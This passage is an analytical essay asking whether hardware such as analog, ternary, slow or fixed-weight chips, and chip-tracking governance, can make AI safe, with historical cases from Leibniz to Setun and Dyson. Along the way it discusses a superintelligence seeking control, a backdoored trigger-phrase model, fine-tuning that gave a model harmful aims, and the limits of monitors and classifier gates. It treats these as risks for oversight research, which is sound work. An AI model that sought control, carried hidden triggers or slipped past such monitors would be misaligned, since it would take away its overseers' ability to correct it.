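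Bekkers and Ciaunica's charge of a category error depends on biological idealism, their metaphysical theory that experience is fundamental and life is its necessary physical sign. Someone who rejects the theory may be wrong about consciousness but hasn't confused two categories. They also compare a simulated mind to a simulated kidney, which filters no blood. But a simulation of arithmetic does real arithmetic, and the two sides disagree about whether a simulated mind would likewise have real experience. Bekkers and Ciaunica concede that their criterion doesn't strictly require carbon chemistry, and that an artificial system that truly produced itself would meet it.

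*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily people misunderstand each other on this subject. It sorts fourteen objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up. It also distinguishes objections that only challenge functionalism from those that make digital consciousness unlikely and those that make it impossible. Whether functionalism is true and whether a digital machine can be conscious are separate questions. Someone could believe that consciousness is a form of computation that only analog machines can perform, or reject functionalism and still think that a digital machine with the right wiring would be conscious.

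Campero and colleagues disagree among themselves about the objections to machine consciousness and think no one can currently settle them. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and an AI's own reports can't serve as one, because it could have learned to write about pain from human texts whether or not it feels any. A reviewer who dismisses a proposal because "machines obviously can't be conscious", or accepts one because "only the computation matters", is assuming an answer that specialists still dispute.

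### What an answer would leave open

If an AI is conscious, people may owe it something, and deleting or retraining it might wrong it. That is a good reason to study AI consciousness, but it concerns how we should treat the machine, not what the machine will do. Doubting that machines can be conscious is no reason to be complacent about AI risk. Bekkers and Ciaunica put the chance of AI consciousness near zero, but they still regard a non-biological superintelligence as a powerful agent that people would need to control. They think it might be more dangerous because it wouldn't share our vulnerability.

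The main theories of consciousness also make it hard to see how adding consciousness to a machine could improve its values. If functionalism is true, any system with the right organisation is conscious, so engineers can't add consciousness without changing the organisation. If integrated information theory is true, the same program could run on a conscious chip and on an unconscious one, and make the same choices on both. In either case, the program's organisation determines what the system does, and researchers can study that organisation without knowing whether the system is conscious.

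An exception would be a theory on which consciousness gives a system abilities that no digital program can have. Campero and colleagues include such views among the objections about inputs and outputs. A proponent could name a task that only a conscious machine can perform, and others could test the claim. The proponent would still have to show that a machine with this ability makes better moral choices, since it could also use the ability to do harm.

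## Safety properties that hardware does settle

A motor that can lift at most 5 kilograms won't lift a 10-kilogram box, whatever software controls it. This argument involves a physical property (the motor's maximum force), a mechanism (the box's weight exceeds that force) and an effect that anyone can test with a box. Some safety claims about computer hardware have the same form. They concern how easily people can copy a system, how fast it runs, whether anyone can change it, and where and how much people use it. People can evaluate these claims without a theory of meaning or consciousness, but can't infer from them what the system will try to do.

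### Copying

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Geoffrey Hinton, 2023) contrasts two ways to build a machine that learns. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but any number of them can run exactly the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. The alternative is a low-power analog computer that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the learned weights work only on that device, so the knowledge is lost when the device breaks.

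*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that analog hardware saves energy by using the physics of its parts to calculate directly, so small differences between parts affect the result. These differences come from manufacturing. A learning algorithm can compensate for them, but the network then fits only the device it learned on.

Suppose one connection in a network must turn an input of 1 into an output of 0.6. On chip A, the connection's memory cell passes 20 percent more current than it should, so training sets the weight to 0.5. On chip B, the corresponding cell passes 20 percent less than it should, so training sets the weight to 0.75.

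| Weight | Output on chip A | Output on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (learned on A) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 (learned on B) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.625 (the average) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each chip works only with its own weight, and the average of the two weights is wrong for both. Digital copies don't have this problem, so thousands of them can study different data, average the changes to their weights, and all benefit from what each one learned. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they do this. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the exchange carries about as much information as ten billion sentences of 100 letters each.

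Hinton concludes that digital AI may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that we probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. His abstract's stated priority is to ensure that such systems never want control. His conclusions also suggest building mortal machines for safety, since they can't easily pool what they learn or spread copies of themselves, but the abstract doesn't propose this.

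The argument from device variation is sound, but it doesn't apply to all analog chips. In the analog arrays discussed earlier, engineers load weights trained on a digital computer, and anyone with the weight file can load it onto another chip. Device variation is a barrier to copying only when a machine has learned to depend on its own irregularities.

Machines of that kind are still small. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) describes training on real memristors with Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which needs a good model of the hardware to work backwards from an error and calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Forward-Forward instead runs the network forwards on "positive" and "negative" examples and adjusts each layer to respond differently to the two. In tests, it needed about as many programming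 pulses per memristor as backpropagation did. That is encouraging for small devices, but Hinton writes in his abstract that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

An engineer could try to get past the barrier by digitising the weights. On chip A, measuring the cell's output gives an effective weight of 0.6, which any digital computer can use. Repeating this for a trillion cells would be laborious, especially if each responds to its inputs in a slightly different way. But noise limits the precision worth recording. At 8 bits per cell, a trillion cells would fill one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

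Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. On the first, a mortal computation is a normal Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows. It is then hard to copy because information is missing, and better measurement would make copying easier. On the second, it goes beyond some limits of Turing computation, and even better measurement might not be enough to copy it. The second reading is a much larger claim and would need the same evidence as any other claim to have built a hypercomputer.

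The other route is to train a second device on the first one's outputs. Hinton accepts that this works but calls it "a slow and painful process". It may be easier for machines than for people, because a language model can supply a probability for every token it might have written, which gives the student much more information than the chosen token alone. The student can also be digital, so people can copy it as often as they like once it is trained. The student would only approximate its teacher, so researchers would have to test its values again.

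Mortality therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out. A proposal could quantify the slowdown by reporting the measured time a second device takes to reach a given level of performance.

Mortal hardware would also have drawbacks for safety. Kaya's experiments on rounding and refusals required many altered copies of the same model, which a mortal machine could not provide. Nor could its developers restore an earlier version if training went wrong. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster describe devices made by letting a drop of liquid containing nanowires dry on a surface. Each drop dries into a different network, so no two devices are alike. But new devices could be cheap to make and might not need a clean room, and Rager and Webster warn that this would make it harder for governments to monitor AI.

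### Speed

Another proposal would run an AI with better than human judgment on something much slower than an electronic chip, such as DNA or a chemical reaction. The reasoning treats an AI's total intelligence as a product:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents.

If the AI thinks better, its designers can compensate by slowing it down, which gives people time to check its work. They could slow an ordinary computer too, but someone could later remove that limit, whereas no software update can raise the maximum rate of a chemical reaction.

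How much thinking a slowdown leaves depends on the starting speed. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites HC1, a chip from the start-up Taalas that runs a small language model at about 10,000 tokens per second for each user. Slowed a thousandfold, the chip would produce about 10 tokens per second for each user and would take a year to do what it now does in 8 hours and 46 minutes. The table assumes that a token is three quarters of a word and that a full-time reader reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

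| Slowdown | Words written in a year | Work needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 billion | About 7,900 full-time readers |
| 1,000 times | 240 million | About 8 full-time readers |
| 10,000 times | 24 million | One reader, for most of the year |
| 1,000,000 times | 240,000 | One reader, for two days |

A thousandfold slowdown makes the output manageable for a small team, although checking an argument takes longer than reading it. The same slowdown would not be enough for a system that started out a thousand times faster. Faster systems are conceivable, including analog ones. Ulmann and colleagues report that single-chip analog computers can run more than a million times faster than the standard setting, at which a basic integration takes one second. Wright and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical optical network with a trillion weights could complete one pass in about 100 nanoseconds,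 compared with 25 milliseconds on digital chips. A proposal for a slow substrate therefore has to specify a speed, because "analog" or "brain-inspired" doesn't imply one.

The formula is the weakest part of the reasoning. It implies that speed and quality can substitute for each other, but a chess beginner given a thousand times longer for each move will still lose to a grandmaster. Similarly, a slow AI could still produce a plan whose flaws no reviewer can find, because the slowdown gives reviewers more time without making them better at judging the plan.

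Limiting operations per second is also different from limiting results. A pocket calculator is very slow by modern standards, yet it multiplies faster than any person. With a more efficient algorithm, the same slow substrate could support much faster thinking.

The guarantee covers the device but not the model, because any fast computer with enough memory can emulate the slow system without its slowness. Developers would probably train the model on fast chips before moving it to the slow ones, so a fast version would exist from the start. They would also be competing with companies whose systems answer immediately.

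If a machine needs an hour for each step and has no access to faster hardware, a supervisor has an hour to stop it before the next step. Researchers could test how much the extra time helps by running a strong model slowly on ordinary computers and having people, or a weaker model at full speed, try to catch its mistakes.

### Permanence

HC1 is fast partly because its manufacturer built the model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the chip's circuits. Wright and colleagues propose going much further with "physical foundation models", in which the structure of a material holds the weights and its natural behaviour performs the calculation. Their main example is a block of glass with tiny variations in how it bends light. Pulses of light carry the input in at one end, and detectors read the result at the other. They roughly estimate that a trillion weights would fit in a glass rod one metre long and one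 millimetre across, but nobody has built one.

Their reasons are speed, energy and size. A rewritable memory cell may take up more than ten times the area of a read-only one. They accept that nobody could update most of the weights after manufacture, and suggest replacing the hardware about once a year, roughly as often as companies release new models.

If the hardware has no means of changing a network's weights, nobody can retrain it, because training works by adjusting those weights. An inspector could check this by looking for write circuits. Such hardware would have prevented the fine-tuning that gave GPT-4o harmful aims after 6,000 examples of insecure code.

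But the mechanism protects bad values as effectively as good ones. A network's output *y* depends on its weights *w* and its input *x*:

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*).

Fixing *w* fixes the response to every *x*, including inputs that nobody tried before manufacture. If the network helps with 5 percent of the harmful requests in some large collection and refuses the others, it will keep helping with that 5 percent. Suppose its developers discover this in March and the next chip arrives in January. On ordinary hardware they could send out corrected weights within days, but with fixed weights they have to withdraw the chip, put a filter in front of it or accept the fault for ten months.

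Fixed weights don't guarantee constant behaviour either. A manufacturer who built Betley and colleagues' trigger-phrase model into glass would preserve the trigger as well.

The fixed network would also be only part of the system. Wright and colleagues expect to combine it with programmable hardware that adapts it to particular tasks, and they leave open whether a small fraction of the weights should stay adjustable. A programmable stage after the fixed network could reverse its decisions as easily as swapping two commands reversed the thermostat. Some programmable hardware may be unavoidable, because a physical network won't exactly match the model its makers trained, and the mismatch needs correcting. Because of this mismatch, the makers would also have to repeat the original model's safety tests on the finished device.

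Freezing the whole network avoids the drift in meaning that threatens IMCA+'s permanent rules, but freezing one copy doesn't affect the others. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, so anyone can retrain them on a GPU.

### Location, access and counting

Governments already restrict who may buy advanced AI chips. Hardware-enabled governance would help enforce such rules through the chips themselves, which could report their location, limit how people use them or record how much computation they perform.

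Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply proves much less, since busy networks also cause delays. Nvidia had developed software of this kind by December 2025, as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). GuruFocus' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech to Curb Smuggling of AI Chips* explains that the software estimates a chip's country partly from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

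The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding it and two related bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), this was the last approval needed from a lawmaker, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but had not passed this one as of 4 December.

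The act would not necessarily put tracking in every chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists regular audits of the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed messages to a trusted server as possible mechanisms. The version the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that this is too slow. Rehman also argues that the text calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require random ones, like those nuclear inspectors use.

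The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

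Other proposals would go beyond verifying location. In a 2024 RAND paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues described chips that run only for a licensed amount of processing, and chips that connect at full speed only to a fixed set of others. The second design would make it harder to assemble a large cluster. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The Chip Security Act's central requirement is to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and it would not require chips to meter computation.

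These are good arguments from hardware. A delay limits how far away a chip can be, a licence limits how much processing it can do, and engineers can test both. But physical measurements can be narrow. A location check can correctly place a chip in a permitted country without identifying a customer who uses it over the internet from a restricted one. Congress is addressing remote access separately, through a provision in the AI Overwatch Act, one of the two companion bills.

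### The semantic gap

Computer security researchers call this limit the semantic gap. Peter Chen and Brian Noble used the term in 2001, when they proposed running security services underneath a computer's operating system, where an attacker who controls the operating system can't easily interfere with them. The drawback is that the monitor has access to memory, disk blocks and network packets, while the people using it care about files, users and programs. Somebody has to supply the rules that connect the two. An operating system's designers can write these rules down because they decided how it lays out files in memory, but nobody has a comparable list for what counts as harm.

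A meter that counts operations would record 10<sup>25</sup> of them if ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ran for a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. One customer could use the chips for a weather model and another for a weapons model. Both programs would divide space into small cells and repeatedly update the pressure and temperature in each cell from the values in neighboring cells.

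| | Weather model | Weapons model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations counted | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Time on 10,000 chips | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| A typical operation | 0.37 × 12 + 5 = 9.44 | 0.37 × 12 + 5 = 9.44 |
| What 9.44 represents | Air pressure over a city | Pressure inside a weapon |

The meter is exact, and its two readings are identical. The last row depends on where the input numbers came from and what the customer will do with the results, which are not facts about the chip. In the terms used earlier, the regulator wants to know about content, which the meter doesn't measure because it counts vehicles.

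An exact count of training operations is still useful. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Officials use the count to decide which developers to question, and they find out what the model does by asking and testing. The threshold needs periodic revision. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

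Hardware can provide more than a count. Real weather and weapons programs differ in how they use memory, and a monitor could learn to recognise the patterns from labelled examples, though its classifications would be estimates with an error rate. A chip can also calculate a program's fingerprint, a short number that in practice changes if the code changes, and run only programs whose fingerprints are on an approved list. This check is close to exact, but it establishes only that the program is the one inspectors examined, so the chip will still run a dangerous program if they misjudged it.

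Some controls avoid the gap between substrate and semantics because they treat all computations alike. Cutting the power or letting a licence expire stops a weather model and a weapons model equally well. But a hardware gate meant to block only harmful uses, such as the one in Ternary Moral Logic, needs a classifier to identify them, and it can be no more accurate than that classifier.

Suppose a gate handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The gate therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, and lets 50 harmful ones through. Even if the gate never fails and nobody can tamper with it, those figures stay the same. An improved classifier that catches 99 percent of the harmful requests would let 10 through.

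The hardware can still be worth having, because a classifier that an intruder can switch off may stop nothing. But an engineer who wants to reduce the 50 has to improve the classifier itself, with better examples of harmful and harmless requests and better tests of its mistakes.

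## Earlier cases, from Leibniz's binary numbers to ternary and analog computers

People drew conclusions about minds and morals from codes and machine parts long before anyone worked on AI safety. Some were excellent mathematicians or engineers, and they usually started from something true. Because we know how their ideas turned out, the weak step in their reasoning is easier to find than one in a new proposal.

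### Leibniz's 1 and 0

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, invented binary arithmetic in the late 1670s. He saw no benefit in it and told hardly anyone for nearly twenty years. In 1694 or 1695, while making notes on a book by the mathematician Erhard Weigel, he noticed that making every number out of 1 and 0 resembled the Christian doctrine that God made everything out of nothing.

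Lloyd Strickland explains the idea in *Leibniz on Number Systems*. In Leibniz's philosophy, created things share God's power, wisdom and goodness, but only in a limited way. The 1 stands for God, who gives them these perfections, and the 0 stands for nothing, the source of their limits. Leibniz soon used this to explain wrongdoing. In December 1695 he sketched a book defending God's justice, in which creatures are liable to sin because they are limited. He compared their origin from God and nothing to the origin of numbers from 1 and 0.

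*Leibniz on Binary* (Strickland and Lewis, 2022) includes an essay of May 1696 whose title links 1 and 0 to "the Mystery of Creation", and a letter of January 1697 to Duke Rudolph August of Brunswick. Leibniz wanted the duke to issue a medal on the theme, but the duke ordered three wax seals instead. Leibniz also wrote to Jesuit missionaries in China, hoping that binary would make creation from nothing more plausible to non-Christians. In *Leibniz to Bouvet*, a letter of August 1705, he still hoped that the Chinese emperor would enjoy this "important analogy".

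Two digits are enough to write any whole number, but this is a fact about notation, and other notations work just as well. Thirteen is 1101 in binary and 111 in ternary, since 9 + 3 + 1 = 13. The ternary form has no 0, so the 0 in 1101 can't show that thirteen depends on nothingness. Leibniz was well placed to check whether his conclusion would hold in another base, because he had worked out arithmetic in base 16 in 1679.

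Strickland's second objection is that binary builds larger numbers by using more digits, whereas Leibniz's God gives each creature a limited share of his own perfections. Fractions between 0 and 1 would have fitted the theology better, but Leibniz did not put it that way.

Leibniz mostly called the idea an analogy, and it is harmless as a religious symbol. It is a bad argument when used to explain sin or persuade an unbeliever. The analogy does not appear in the *Theodicy* he published in 1710, so he may have come to see this himself.

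One of the missionaries, Joachim Bouvet, made a mistake of his own when he concluded from the *Yijing*, an ancient book of divination, that the ancient Chinese had known binary arithmetic. The book contains 64 figures of six lines each, and every line is either broken or unbroken. Bouvet read broken lines as 0 and unbroken ones as 1, and in the order he sent to Leibniz, the figures run from 0 to 63. The full set of six-line figures will always match the six-digit binary numbers, because there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 of each, so only the order could be evidence. But the order Bouvet sent dates from the eleventh century. In the older, traditional order, the first six figures are 63, 0, 34, 17, 58 and 23.

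Leibniz believed Bouvet and wrote his paper on binary within a week. Strickland argues in *In the Beginning Was Binary* that these two ideas, about creation and about China, kept people discussing binary until engineers found a use for it. Binary was a sound invention even though it became famous for two poor reasons.

### Digital words and analog gestures

Between 1946 and 1953, the Macy conferences in the United States brought together mathematicians, engineers, psychologists and anthropologists to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Around 1950, the participants argued about whether the nervous system is digital or analog. A nerve cell either fires or does not, but the chemistry around it varies continuously. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, one of the participants, later applied the terms "digital" and "analog" to human communication.

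In an essay in the 1968 volume *Animal Communication*, Bateson contrasted speech with gesture, facial expression and tone of voice. He argued that if language had evolved to replace these older signals, they should have declined, as flint-shaping did once people had metal. Instead they grew richer and developed into music, ballet and poetry. Bateson inferred that they convey love, hate, respect, fear and dependency, which words convey badly. In his example, a girl whose boyfriend says he loves her would be wise to pay more attention to his voice and movements than to his words.

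Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson had drawn the contrast more sharply in 1967. In a passage reproduced in neoscenes' *analogic lies*, they wrote that where relationship is the central issue, "digital language is almost meaningless". They thought it hard to lie or to say "not" in the analogic mode. A person can write "I am not going to hit you" but has no obvious gesture for it.

Much of this is good observation of people, but "digital" no longer has its engineering meaning, which describes how a physical signal carries symbols. Wanterfall (2020), in an online guide to Watzlawick's axioms, warns readers that the word here refers to discrete, defined elements of communication, usually words, and not to computers. Watzlawick and colleagues also distinguish signs by how they relate to what they stand for. The word "anger" doesn't resemble anger, while a raised voice gets louder as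 the anger grows.

Tone of voice is analogic communication in Watzlawick's sense, but a telephone call can carry it as a digital signal in the engineer's sense. An ordinary digital line measures the caller's voice 8,000 times a second and sends each measurement as a number, and the listener still hears the voice shake. Negation is not limited to digital devices either. A thermostat with a bimetal strip is analog, and it turns the furnace on when the room is not warm enough.

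Bateson's essay gives a better explanation of why gestures matter. People have little voluntary control over them, which makes them more honest, and actors and confidence tricksters who do control them find it harder to be believed. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the signal is continuous. Bateson's definition of meaning also covers every kind of code. A message has meaning if it helps the receiver guess something else, as "it is raining" helps someone guess what they will see from the window. By that definition, a digital recording of a trembling voice has meaning just as the voice itself does.

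Bateson and Watzlawick were writing about people and animals. A reader who concluded from their work that a digital computer cannot represent love or fear would be adding a mistaken inference of their own. Asking whether "digital" describes the signal or the signal's relation to what it stands for would prevent this mistake.

### The Setun computer

The Soviet engineer Nikolai Brusentsov and a small group at Moscow State University began designing Setun in 1956 and had it ready by December 1958. They wanted a cheap, simple computer for schools, laboratories and factories. Vacuum tubes were unreliable and they could not get transistors, so they designed circuits around miniature magnetic cores and diodes. In their own history of the project, Brousentsov, Maslov and colleagues, in *Development of ternary computers at Moscow State University*, report that the ternary version of these circuits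 was faster and more reliable than the binary version, and needed fewer parts and less power. (Brousentsov is another spelling of Brusentsov.)

Setun used balanced ternary, which has the digits −1, 0 and 1. Rounding also takes almost no extra work in this system. Dropping the digits after the point gives the nearest whole number, because those digits can never add up to more than half a unit. For example, 2⅔ is 3 − ⅓, written with a 1 in the threes place, a 0 in the ones place and a −1 in the thirds place, so dropping the last digit leaves 3. In binary, 2¾ is 10.11, and dropping the digits after the point leaves 2, so the machine needs another step to reach 3.

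Soviet factories built about 50 Setun machines, 30 of which went to universities and colleges. Production stopped in 1965 although customers were still asking for more. Brousentsov and colleagues blame officials who disliked an unplanned university project, and add that the binary replacement performed no better and cost more than 2.5 times as much. A 1970 article in a RAND Corporation journal claimed that serial production had "failed miserably". That seems unfair, because *SETUN's reflections*, a study of how Western scientists saw the machine, points out that the American company DEC also built 50 of its PDP-1 computers in the early 1960s. The sources disagree about reliability. Brusentsov reported that the machines were usable 90 percent of the time, while three American reviewers wrote in the 1970s that poor hardware had held Setun back.

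The designers gave American visitors two different reasons for choosing base 3. In 1959 they explained that it uses equipment most efficiently. This holds if the equipment needed for a digit is proportional to the number of values the digit can take. To cover a million numbers, binary needs 20 digits at 2 units of equipment each, or 40 units. Ternary needs 13 digits at 3 units each, or 39, and decimal needs 6 at 10 each, or 60. For long numbers, ternary needs about 5 percent less equipment than binary. But the group had no three-state part, so they built a four-state one and left one state idle, apart from its possible use in checking for errors. Leaving it idle wastes about 21 percent of the part's capacity, which is more than the 5 percent saved by using base 3.

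They had given a better reason a year earlier. Their magnetic cores were so imperfect that each digit needed two anyway, and a pair could hold three states. If so, ternary was a clever way to store more in the same cores.

Neither reason concerns thinking, and people could have learned little about ternary reasoning from Setun, because its only logical operation was a digit-by-digit version of AND. George Epstein, Gideon Frieder and David Rine, who reviewed the field in 1977, called Setun "completely unsuitable" for evaluating ternary logic.

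### Hegel, brains and a ternary machine in Buffalo

Some Western thinkers hoped a third value would do more than improve arithmetic. *Hegel 2.0* (Weatherby, 2017) begins their story with Warren McCulloch, who had shown with Walter Pitts in 1943 that networks of simplified on-off neurons could compute anything a Turing machine could. McCulloch turned down an invitation to Moscow in the early 1960s. In an essay about it, he attacked a Soviet doctrine that machines could never think, because thinking is "dialectical" and belongs only to humans, who have a social history and language. He answered with examples of what machines were already doing, such as learning and beating their inventors at games, but he did not discuss Setun.

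McCulloch's friend Gotthard Günther, a German-born logician, wanted a logic with more than two values. The philosopher Hegel had taught that thought develops through contradictions, and Günther believed two-valued logic could describe objects but not a mind aware of itself. In an afterword to the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, he argued that nobody could develop circuits for self-conscious robots without Hegel's metaphysics.

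The physical basis for this was the on-off switch, in machines and supposedly in brains. Günther and the earlier philosopher Oliver Reiser even thought that people could not think directly in many-valued terms, because the brain's own switches have two settings. But the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had worked out a three-valued logic in 1920. If neurons really are two-state switches, his work shows that a brain made of them can reason about a third value. In a 1956 letter, Günther himself wrote that his theory would explain how to connect two-valued "electron-brains" in sequence so that they delivered many-valued functions. If that is possible, a system built from two-state parts is not limited to two-valued logic.

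In the early 1970s, Gideon Frieder of the State University of New York at Buffalo wanted a ternary computer so that he could compare ternary and binary arithmetic and logic. His computer, TERNAC, was a FORTRAN program that ran on a binary machine, the Burroughs B1700. Asked in 2005 why the research had stopped, Frieder replied that "we were victims to our own success". The team had found that binary hardware could carry out ternary arithmetic and logic, so anyone who wanted a ternary computer could have one as software. Meanwhile, binary chips were improving so quickly that ternary ones could not compete on cost.

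This was the emulation test, decades before the present proposals for ternary AI chips. It showed that a binary machine could follow ternary rules, but not whether ternary hardware might one day be cheaper or faster.

### What Brusentsov claimed for ternary thinking

Brusentsov thought the third value was more than a matter of engineering. He and his colleagues wrote that ternary logic agrees better with nature and with informal human thinking. Brusentsov and Vladimirova (2008) went further in a very short Russian-language paper, *Two-Valued Logic and the Adequacy of Informatics*, blaming the impossibility of artificial intelligence on binary computing and its two-valued logic.

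Brusentsov and Vladimirova argue that two-valued logic cannot really draw a conclusion because it has no relation of necessary consequence. They identify a real difficulty, since standard logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. For example, "if Moscow is in Peru, then two is odd" is true even though its two parts are unrelated. They prefer Aristotle's form "all *x* are *y*", read so that opposites exist side by side.

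But a binary computer can handle that too. On one interpretation, their reading of "all swans are white" means that white swans exist, things that are neither swans nor white exist, and non-white swans do not. A program can search a database for all three, and the statement holds if it finds the first two but not the third. Each search has a yes-or-no result, so two-valued steps can express the relation that two-valued logic supposedly lacks. A logician may still prefer one of the many other accounts of "if", but the same computer can run all the usual ones.

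The prediction about AI has not held up well. Claude, which helped find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, runs on binary chips. A defender could reply that Claude is not truly intelligent, but would then need to explain what it lacks and how a third digit would supply it.

Brusentsov's own group had already supplied the best evidence against the claim. After the university stopped work on a second ternary machine, Setun 70, the group wrote DSSP, a programming system that emulated the machine's architecture on binary computers. They report that DSSP kept the advantages of their programming method, which had made programs three to five times easier to write and change. The useful part of Setun 70 was a way of organising programs, which transferred easily to binary hardware.

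The argument has continued anyway. The abstract of *Ternary Dialectical Informatics*, from 2011, accuses binary informatics of suppressing "the natural intellect of students". Its English is rough, but it seems to allow that binary machines could produce an artificial intellect, the reverse of the 2008 claim. Suleimenov argues in *Multi-Valued Logics as an Advanced Basis for Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot come close to human intelligence if it is limited to binary logic. The paper proposes flexible algorithms that use many-valued logic, which do not require a new chip.

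### Dyson's "The Third Law"

George Dyson, a historian of technology, argues in *The Third Law* (2019) that people worry too much about intelligent machines and too little about control. Programmers write the code of digital computers, and in his view people stay in charge as long as machines need programmers. Nervous systems, by contrast, evolved, and Dyson regards them as analog computers with no code and no programmer. They learn, among other things, to control their surroundings. Dyson expects the next revolution to come from analog systems that digital programming cannot control.

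Dyson mentions brain-inspired processors, but most of his examples of analog computing are very large networks. In one, a company gives drivers a live traffic map in exchange for their speed and position, and the map starts to direct the traffic. In another, students pass round a simple program that records their friendships, and the record becomes the social life it was meant to describe. Dyson sums this up as "Bits are the new electrons". The rate at which messages flow matters more in such systems than any single bit, much as the flow of electrons matters in a vacuum tube.

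A small example supports the point about control. Suppose 3,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and road B takes 20 minutes plus one for every 100 cars. If everyone takes A, the trip lasts 40 minutes, so some drivers see on the map that B is quicker and switch. They stop switching when 2,000 are on A and 1,000 on B, because both roads then take 30 minutes. Nobody chose that split, and it isn't written in the map's code.

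Every message in this example is digital, and so is the map. Dyson acknowledges that digital computers run the code of his social network, and that there is "no precise distinction between analog and digital computing". His examples use "analog" in an unusual sense, closer to a network whose overall behaviour nobody wrote down. A system can be analog in the ordinary sense without having this property, and the reverse is also true. The bimetal thermostat is analog in the ordinary sense, and its owner controls it completely. The language model that developed harmful aims after training on insecure code ran on digital chips, and nobody had programmed those aims.

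The computing in Dyson's examples is already digital, so making everything else in them digital would not restore control. His warning still holds without the word "analog", and it becomes more urgent because it applies to systems that exist now. Someone who took the word literally might monitor analog chips and feel safe about everything else.

Dyson's title refers to a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. He adds that people can build things they do not understand, and concludes that "provably 'good' AI" is a myth. This part of the argument is about complexity, so it would apply equally to digital machines. It goes too far if it rules out every guarantee, since a weak motor limits what a robot can lift whether or not anyone understands the robot's software. Such a limit is far from proof that the robot is good, and Dyson may be right that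 nobody will produce that proof.

The older hope for ternary hardware is still around. In *The trinary dream endures*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) likes the idea of a machine whose basic vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe". Sloan imagines this difference carrying up through the layers of software to give programs "subtler, richer values", but admits that this is "probably a bit much". Anyone arguing for the idea would have to explain what happens at each layer. The third state also might not mean "maybe", since Sloan mentions "don't care" as another possible reading.

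### The pattern

In each case, the argument started from a real difference between codes or devices and relied on a word with two meanings to reach a conclusion about minds, morals or control.

| Word | Meaning in the engineering or the notation | Meaning in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" (Leibniz) | The digit 0 | The source of a creature's limits |
| "Digital" (Watzlawick and colleagues) | Carried by separate symbols | Expressed in words and not in tone or gesture |
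| "Two-valued" (Günther, Brusentsov) | Built from parts with two states | Able to reason only in terms of true and false |
| "Analog" (Dyson) | Using a continuous quantity to stand for a number | Beyond the control of programmers |

Ternary Moral Logic uses "binary" in the same way. The cases differ in how much remains when the writer has to keep to one meaning. Dyson still has a serious worry about networks that nobody controls, and Bateson still has a plausible theory of why people trust a tone of voice. Brusentsov still has a well-designed computer, but he has to give up his claim about intelligence. Leibniz also saw an image of God's creation in the same two digits that Brusentsov thought stopped people from thinking properly, and the digits themselves give no reason to prefer either reading.

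## Criteria for reviewing a proposal, with one paper reviewed in full

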